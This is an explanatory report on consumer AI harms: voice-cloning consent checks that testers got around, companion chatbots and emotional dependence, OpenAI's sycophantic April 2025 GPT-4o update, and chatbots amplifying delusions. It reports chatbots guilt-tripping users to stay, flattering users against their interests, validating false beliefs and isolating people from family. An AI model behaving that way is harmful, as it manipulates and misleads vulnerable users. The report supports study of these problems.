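Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025, examined products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Testers from the US consumer organisation tried to clone voices from publicly available audio, as a scammer might.

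Four of the six voice-cloning products tested, all except Descript and Resemble AI, had no technical way to check that the speaker had agreed. They generally asked users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice (Gülen, 2025), which a scammer can do falsely. Descript and Resemble AI made misuse harder, but the testers found ways around their protections too, according to BGR.

Some of the companies pointed to other defences, such as watermarks hidden in the recordings. A watermark may help an investigator trace a clip afterwards, but it does not warn the person who answers the phone. The check covered only six products and could not show how often criminals used them, but it did show that an outside tester with a sample recording could find the weakness before anyone lost money.

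The complaint against Speechify suggests that this weakness remained more than a year later. The Consumer Federation of America filed it on 27 July 2026 with law students from the University of California, Los Angeles. They cloned the voices of a private person and former US president Joe Biden. Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read aloud, apparently to confirm that the speaker was present and willing. According to the Consumer Federation of America, the software did not check whether the recording matched the script, and users could skip the reading by uploading an audio file. They then had to tick a box to say that they had the right to use the voice.

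In the complaint, a campaign group alleges that these practices are unfair and deceptive. These are allegations, not court findings, and the tests show what the product allowed but don't show that criminals used it. Speechify also has a legitimate purpose. Its founder, Cliff Weitzman, created it to help with his own dyslexia, and many people need software that reads text aloud.

### Rules on cloned voices

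The students chose Biden's voice because automated calls in January 2024 had used a copy of it to tell New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary election. The following month, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent before using one. The commission later fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million.

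The ruling gives authorities another way to pursue callers they can identify. It is less useful against anonymous gangs that are already breaking fraud laws, and it doesn't require makers of voice-cloning products to check for consent.

Consumer Reports' *Let's stop the artificial intelligence scams!* (March 2025) noted that no federal law specifically prohibited copying someone's voice with AI without their consent. The FTC had banned the impersonation of governments and businesses and proposed extending the ban to individuals. According to Consumer Reports' comments to the agency, the proposal would also have made companies liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that customers would use their products for such impersonation. That would have given developers a much stronger reason to test their consent checks.

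Some states have gone further, and the complaint relies partly on Tennessee's ELVIS Act and on digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington State. Its prospects at the federal level are less certain. Mondaq's *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* compares several recent cases and concludes that the FTC probably won't punish a company merely for selling a tool that someone else might misuse. The allegation about the script may be easier to pursue because it concerns what Speechify led its own customers to believe about their protection.

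## Do companion chatbots make people emotionally dependent?

People can become attached to a companion chatbot even when they know it is software, whereas a voice-clone scam usually fails once the victim realises that the caller is a fake. Attachment alone is not emotional reliance, and researchers who measure attachment often cannot show that it has harmed the user.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 4% did so daily. Most used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few used companion apps.

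### Features that encourage attachment

Apps such as Replika and Character.AI give a chatbot a name and a personality that stay much the same from day to day. The software behind many chatbots also stores facts about the user and feeds them to the model in later conversations, so a companion can ask how yesterday's job interview went.

Chatbots are available at three in the morning, when friends are asleep. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that this reliability makes it harder to go back to human support, which is sometimes late, distracted or unavailable. They add that people often first turn to a chatbot for a practical task. Somebody who asks for help with a tense email may end up complaining about the colleague who will receive it, and a warm reply gives them a reason to confide again.

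Affectionate replies can come from a character's written description or from post-training, which rewards answers that people rate highly. Kirk and colleagues had an AI model score 100 chatbot models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as simulating emotion and expressing personal interest in the user. The scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

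### What happens when a user says goodbye

Some companion apps discourage people from leaving a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and classified them by hand.

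In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, while others hinted at a secret or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none.

The apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so their owners have a reason to prolong conversations. But the audit could not show whether anyone had designed these farewells. A model that has learned to play a needy lover might produce them without being specifically instructed to.

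The researchers then measured the effect on people in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each participant spent 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot built for the study, said goodbye and received one of six replies. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When it said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Even the least effective form of pressure, in which the chatbot claimed to exist only for the user, kept people in the conversation for 42 seconds.

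Curiosity and anger explained the extra time, not enjoyment. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The experiment shows that a company can be wrong to treat longer sessions as a sign of happier users. It does not show dependence, since participants spent only an extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot.

### When a company changes the companion

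In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from its companion app, Replika. Italy's data-protection authority had shortly before ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. Companions that had been affectionate began to deflect users' advances. Users described the change as losing a partner, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted suicide-prevention information. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February.

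De Freitas and colleagues describe these reactions as grief-like. An earlier study of Replika users found similar distress, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). Participants experienced the chatbot as intimate and always present, and reported intense loss when the company altered or ended the relationship.

The same thing happened with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025. Users protested against the loss of GPT-4o under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored the old model for paying users, then withdrew it in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines the protest. One user wrote of being "in full grief mode" and regretted having had no chance to say goodbye to a companion called Hugh. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) describes how members of a Reddit community for people with AI partners exchanged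 instructions for recreating their companions on the new model.

Protesters called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. People may have missed the older models' way of speaking as much as any measurable kindness.

Public posts can't show how many users were attached, because they come from people who felt strongly enough to write them. Grief also doesn't prove that the relationship was bad for the user, since people grieve for good friends too. But it does make the harm harder to correct after release, because a developer that changes a companion it considers too affectionate may hurt the most attached users.

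### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters, many of them created by other users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, began using the app in 2023. According to his mother's lawsuit, he became withdrawn and spent long periods talking to chatbots, especially one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual, and he told the character that he was thinking about suicide. He took his own life in February 2024, shortly after a final exchange in which the character urged him to come home to her.

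In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology earlier that year. She alleged that the app was dangerous for children and that its makers had failed to protect her son or warn parents. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product.

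In October 2025, after other families had sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The ban took full effect in late November, after a period of daily time limits. Teenagers could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories.

The company, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, according to court filings from January 2026. The terms are confidential, and the defendants did not admit liability.

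The case was settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. The chat logs record what he and the software wrote, but not what he would have done without it. A therapist had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder some months before his death. Those could have been a result of his chatbot use or a reason for it, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

### What OpenAI and MIT measured

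OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked papers in 2025 on how ChatGPT affects its users. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined how people behave on the real service. Software searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, so nobody had to read them. The researchers also received 4,076 survey responses in November 2024, including 1,743 from heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode.

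Only a minority of people in the survey considered ChatGPT a friend. Similarly, among about 6,000 heavy voice users, most rarely or never showed signs such as affection or support-seeking in their conversations, while a few showed them in more than half.

The second paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), describes a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

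The trial had nine arms, one for each combination of three ways of using the chatbot and three kinds of conversation. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to a more expressive one. They discussed a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic or whatever they liked. The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires and compared them with the time each person spent on ChatGPT.

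| Outcome and scale | What it measured | People who used ChatGPT longer |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | Feelings of isolation | Were lonelier |
| Socialisation (0–5) | Contact with family and friends | Had less contact |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | Distress at separation and a felt need for the chatbot | Were more dependent |
| Problematic use (1–5) | Compulsive use with harmful consequences | Had more problematic use |

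Most participants were far from dependent. After the first week, their average score was 1.45 on the five-point dependence scale. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so the trial included few people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

At the same level of use, people in both voice groups, including the one with the expressive voice, were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage shrank as daily use increased. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

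### Why heavy use may not be the cause

The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Someone who was becoming lonelier for another reason, such as a separation, might have talked to ChatGPT more because of that loneliness. Poor health could also have increased both loneliness and use by keeping a person at home.

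Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial scores, which helps correct for differences at the start but not for events during the month. They also first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the baseline includes any effect from that week.

The trial had no group that went without AI, so it can't show whether chatting was better or worse than not chatting. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but saw less of other people, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The loss of more than 60% of recruits is also a concern, because people who found the daily conversations unpleasant may have been more likely to drop out.

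A later analysis of the same trial by Shi and colleagues relies more directly on the random assignment. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for a human fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics. This is better evidence that intimate conversations had an effect, though people's stated preferences may differ from whom they turn to when they are upset.

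### Trials that changed the chatbot or took it away

Kirk and colleagues tested relationship-seeking behaviour itself by making five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, that ranged from cold and formal to extremely warm. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken one trait.

The 2,028 adults in the main trial each talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model that either could or could not remember earlier conversations. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

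In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to four points. Yet people who talked to the warm versions reported six points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in the future. Their emotional and social health was no better or worse than that of people who talked to the cold versions.

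Attachment was strongest with moderately warm models, and the researchers estimate that a typical 2025 model was not much less warm than these. Over a month, about 23% of participants came to like the AI less but dislike parting from it more, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. The label describes only the direction in which a person's ratings moved, so it can apply to small changes that are very different from an addiction.

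This is the best evidence here that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. Participants who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. They may have missed a benefit that the political conversations provided.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by 0.1 standard deviations, and its members saw more people in person. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not change measurably. Among the 442 people who answered a later survey, the difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after the break ended.

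Most of these participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so companionship is unlikely to explain much of the result. Some said they had taken questions to friends or colleagues that they would otherwise have asked AI. People who reported using AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping, which is some evidence against the theory that time on ChatGPT directly makes people lonely. The study also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the most attached users.

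Evidence of longer-term effects is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and linked sustained companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, in turn, lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the researchers did not control who kept using the app.

### People who benefit from companions

Some studies find that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, at least for a short time. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief they found in earlier research to users feeling heard. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that people in Guangzhou, China, who used AI for company were less lonely, especially if they had few human connections. Among those users, though, the more dependent were lonelier. The survey took place at one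 point in time, so it can't show which came first.

Other experiments found little effect in either direction. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants spent 21 days either talking to Replika or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and found no overall difference in loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. A smaller experiment, *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, compared friendly AI chat with journaling and found no increase in dependence.

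These trials assigned a companion to people who had not necessarily wanted one, whereas many committed users chose the relationship. Members of the Reddit community celebrate engagements and marriages to AI partners, sometimes with physical rings, and reject outsiders' criticism. Treating every such relationship as a symptom would be patronising. *Irresponsible Counselors* also describes a group of "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness and more problematic use, so a user can gain comfort while becoming dependent.

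### Why scoring single replies missed the harm

A grader who reads a single warm reply has little reason to mark it down. "I'm always here for you" may be a kind thing to say to someone who has just come home from a funeral. It is more worrying as the hundredth such message to a teenager who has stopped seeing friends, but to recognize the problem, the grader would need to know about the earlier messages and the teenager's circumstances.

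In Kirk and colleagues' second trial, a single conversation with a warm model had no detectable effect on people's wish for AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations increased it. A tester who stopped after the first session would have found the warm model more engaging and seen no sign of attachment.

Post-training can make emotional dependence worse. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences in single interactions, when warmth is most appealing. Raters can then score the finished model highly for the same behaviour that later encourages attachment.

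Some of the harm was easier to find. The farewell audit needed only five user messages per conversation. A tester posing as a 14-year-old could also have checked whether a character continued a sexual roleplay or responded badly to talk of suicide. Conversation length does not explain a failure to run such tests. Developers were also familiar with the idea of attachment, since OpenAI had debated Replika internally in 2020–21, but OpenAI had no dedicated test for emotional reliance until October 2025.

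### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first state law of its kind. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not to most customer-service bots or voice assistants. Operators must say that the chatbot is AI if users might otherwise mistake it for a person, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* explains that every three hours they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

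A three-hour reminder would do little for participants in these trials, where even the heaviest ChatGPT user averaged less than half an hour a day. Shi and colleagues object that the law deals with isolated interactions, while preferences change over weeks. They also want the law to clearly cover general-purpose chatbots. They propose a notice when a conversation turns from a task to emotional support, and limits on memory in such conversations.

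California went further on 10 September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. His parents allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him in planning his death. The act replaces SB 243's rules for minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the default settings for children must turn off push notifications, limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and disable lasting memory, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over.

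The time limits target heavy use, but research has not established that heavy use causes the harm. The case for disabling memory is even weaker, because memory made little difference to attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. However, that trial lasted only four weeks and its participants were adults.

The act could also change what developers test. Before offering children a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, an operator must assess its risks and document how it will reduce them. The act also requires independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. OpenAI supports the act, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. McQue's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that, in other states, technology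 companies have tried to write rules that exempt some of their main products.

There is little evidence yet on whether any of these rules reduce emotional reliance. Operators' first annual reports under SB 243 are due in 2027, but Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) describes them as covering crisis referrals and procedures for suicide and self-harm. A company could complete such a report without finding out whether its users had become more attached to the chatbot or were seeing their friends less.

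## How did a flattering ChatGPT update pass its tests in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT even though some of its own testers had doubts. A change in training had unintentionally made the chatbot far too agreeable.

The problem was sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of the truth or their interests. People mocked the flattery, but OpenAI said the updated GPT-4o also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

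OpenAI's own account is unusually detailed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds the recollections of current and former employees. The reporters interviewed more than 40 of them, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

### How several rewards become one score

The scoring stage of post-training is called reinforcement learning, and the score can combine several reward signals. One signal might estimate whether a reply is correct, another whether it is safe and another whether users will like it. In the simplest case, the developer multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results.

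In an invented example, a woman with no business experience tells a chatbot she is about to quit her job and spend her savings on a bookshop. The chatbot could candidly ask about the rent and suggest starting with a market stall, or it could flatter her by praising her courage and telling her to go ahead. The main reward scores the reply's accuracy and usefulness, while the thumbs reward predicts whether she will click thumbs-up.

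| Invented scores out of 10 | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 8 | 5 |
| Thumbs reward | 5 | 9 |
| Total if the main reward counts for 80% and thumbs for 20% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Total if each counts for 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The replies and their separate scores stay the same, but the flattering reply gets the higher combined score once the thumbs reward counts for half. Training repeats this comparison over a huge number of prompts, so even a small scoring advantage can lead the model to flatter users regularly.

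OpenAI added a reward to GPT-4o based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT. The clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each reward.

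The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI said in an early assessment that the combination may have caused the problem. The company had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests how the new reward might have worked. Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies in which a rater has marked the better one. A thumbs rating applies to a single reply, so Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict these ratings. He thinks this reward was too easy to exploit, since reinforcement learning tends to increase whichever reward is easiest to increase. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and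 rates the answer. Thumbs ratings work this way, so the would-be bookseller would be rating a reply about her own plan, which she is unlikely to judge neutrally.

### What each test returned

Engineers made many versions of the update. OpenAI kept the handful with the highest scores on intelligence and safety evaluations and tested them on some users. The version that did best became known internally as HH.

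OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, but the company later concluded that they were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy. Strong safety scores did not rule out sycophancy either, because a model can flatter a user, for example by encouraging them to open a bookshop, without breaking any content rule.

Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred replies from HH, the updated model, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The new reward had already trained the model to win users' approval, which the A/B test then measured, so these results were not the independent support for the update that they appeared to be.

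OpenAI says some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off and some were worried about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish in validating users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

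Both accounts could be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal test finding, but they describe different failures. OpenAI says its testers sensed a problem without naming it, while the employees say that people whose job was to judge ChatGPT's tone had identified the problem before the launch.

No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged it. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Employees told the Times that sycophancy tests were in development. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

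OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the unease of some of its expert testers. It went with the results, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert has some sympathy for the decision, because he estimates that the company had hundreds of measurements to consider and notes that models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down. Still, the good results did not show that the testers were wrong, since none of them measured what the testers had noticed.

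### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

The A/B result may have been right despite the hostile reaction. The test averaged the responses of many people, most of whom probably had ordinary questions, whereas some of the users who complained loudest were deliberately trying to provoke absurd praise, much as a sycophancy test would have.

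By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly while it prepared to replace the model. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

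### The restored version was sycophantic too

OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, which dated from late March and was known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

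Figures from August support the claim that the rollback left a good deal of sycophancy in place. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test that scored replies for sycophancy, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the main GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

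The GPT-4o in this comparison may have differed from the version restored in April because OpenAI had also adjusted its system prompt, though that change should, if anything, have made it less sycophantic. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default on 7 August, more than three months after the rollback. Some of the mental health crises that the Times uncovered happened during those months.

### How much the return rate mattered

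The two accounts broadly agree about the training. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and the employees said that the company gave too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The accounts differ on how much the company's wish to increase usage influenced the launch.

OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it looks at in an A/B test. It attributes the launch to positive signals from people who had tried the model, but does not say whether they returned more often. The return rate is central to the Times account. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, which was controversial with colleagues who cared more about research. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of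 success.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the return rate as a measure, saying that people come back to ChatGPT because it is useful. That is often true, but people may also come back because the chatbot flatters them, and the return rate does not separate the two reasons.

Some people in the industry suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, but Lambert disagreed in May 2025. He pointed out that longer conversations cost OpenAI money, and said that people who train model behaviour at several companies were not thinking about user retention at all. The employees' account could still be true even if trainers don't aim for higher usage, if managers choose between finished models partly by how many users come back.

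Neither account says that OpenAI used the return rate as a reward in training. The employees' evidence also doesn't show that the return rate was decisive, because users preferred HH's replies too, and OpenAI might have launched HH for that reason alone.

The company continued to watch the figure after the rollback. According to four employees, Turley told staff in October 2025 that the safer GPT-5 version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

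### What OpenAI promised and what outsiders can check

OpenAI made many promises in its two statements. The main ones are easier to assess when compared with what the company has since made public.

| Promise | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Block a launch over bad behaviour, even if the A/B test looks good | Outsiders mostly see the launches that went ahead |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | Scores for GPT-5 in August 2025, but no section on sycophancy in the 2026 system cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August update of GPT-5.6 |
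| Improve A/B tests | Live measurements of sycophancy for GPT-5, and of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm for later models |
| Let volunteers try some models early | Hard to judge, because OpenAI promised this only "in some cases" |
| Explain small updates and their known limits | A separate system card for the August 2026 update |
| Give users a choice of personalities | Available by late 2025 |

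OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. If the company measures satisfaction by whether people keep coming back, HH might have passed that test too.

The most important gap is the lack of published sycophancy scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026) cover default ChatGPT models, the kind of release that went wrong in April 2025, but neither gives a sycophancy score. Both give results for emotional reliance and mental health, which OpenAI began testing in October 2025. Those tests could miss a model that praises a terrible business plan without encouraging emotional attachment. The sections on model safety, health and hallucinations in the GPT-6 Astra system card don't give a sycophancy score either. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

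The A/B tests have changed more visibly. In August 2026, the new GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the previous default model on simulated conversations about self-harm. 90.1% of its replies followed OpenAI's rules, compared with 96.7% for the older model. OpenAI released it anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave live data more weight than a warning from another test, but this time it checked that data for bad replies as well as for signs that users were happy.

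Outside researchers have tested some newer models for sycophancy. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played a user who sent five messages and adapted to each reply. Another model then judged whether the chatbot had given in to pressure or flattered the user. GPT-5.6 Sol failed about half of the 390 sycophancy scenarios, and GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4%. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so these are not failure rates for everyday use. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the chatbot's first reply, which suggests a test of single replies would miss most of them.

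*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) also found an improvement, this time in AI agents that keep memories. Sycophancy rates ranged from 54.8% to 87.5% for GPT-5.5, depending on the type of task and the agent software, and from 11.0% to 19.9% for GPT-6 Sol.

Sycophancy can be reduced without retraining the model, but other behavior may get worse. When Pulipaka and colleagues used a system prompt that put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate for sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 3.1%. In separate scenarios that tested whether it responded properly to what users had shared about themselves, its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Another prompt, which asked for warmth as well as accuracy, cut the sycophancy failure rate to 8.2% without making the replies colder, though the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules.

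## Do chatbots cause delusions or amplify them?

Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) cite his case as a delusional spiral and add that the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has recorded almost 300 such cases.

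When a chatbot user has delusions, the chatbot might have made a healthy person ill, worsened an illness that had already begun, or only supplied the subject of a delusion that the person would have developed anyway.

### Delusions, psychosis and "AI psychosis"

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. So someone who wrongly claims to have solved a famous mathematical problem is mistaken rather than delusional if they drop the claim when a mathematician shows them the error. People with persecutory delusions believe that others mean them harm, while people with grandiose delusions believe they have special powers or importance.

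Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality. It can also involve hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and difficulty coping with daily life.

Many clinicians avoid the popular label "AI psychosis" because it names a whole illness when most reports describe only delusions, and because it suggests that AI was the cause. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, prefers the more neutral term "AI-associated delusions", according to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a descriptive term rather than an established diagnosis.

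### How a conversation could strengthen a false belief

The proposed mechanism starts with sycophancy. In an invented example, a man sees a grey van outside his house twice in one week, begins to suspect that someone is watching him, and asks a chatbot whether that could be true. The chatbot tells him that he is right to trust his instincts, which makes the suspicion feel reasonable. It then suggests who might want to watch him and offers to help him list his sightings. He now has a theory and a reason to look for grey vans, which are common enough that he will find some.

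The theory also makes him important, because nobody would pay to watch him unless he knew something valuable. The chatbot praises him for noticing what others miss. His sister thinks the van belongs to a plumber. The chatbot suggests she isn't ready to understand, so he stops talking to her about it and talks to the chatbot more. By the following week, the software has stored his list, and the next conversation starts from the theory instead of the original question.

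Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had experienced such spirals. Many had started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intense work on a shared theory. The chatbot's strong validation sometimes made it seem like an intellectual authority. Some participants sought patents or contacted outsiders about their discoveries, and some lost sleep, money or relationships. These accounts are consistent with chatbot validation contributing to delusions, but the participants already knew how events had turned out, which may have made the steps seem more orderly than they were.

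An account of the mechanism also needs to explain why most people who receive flattering replies never become delusional. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and pattern of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to invent facts. They call this proposal provisional.

### How even a rational user could be misled

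Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether a delusional spiral requires bad reasoning. Their simulated user has to decide whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulation they are safe. She starts out giving each possibility a 50% chance, then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, which determines how far each piece of evidence should change it.

In each round, she states an opinion, and the more confident she is in a claim, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot then looks privately at two new facts. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. Otherwise it points away from the truth, as a news story about one child's severe allergic reaction would. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.

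The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Under these settings, each report of danger multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it. An impartial chatbot rarely makes her this sure, because about 60% of its reports point to the truth. With a sycophantic chatbot, if she starts to suspect early on that vaccines are dangerous, she becomes more likely to say so. The chatbot then responds with another report of danger, which strengthens her suspicion.

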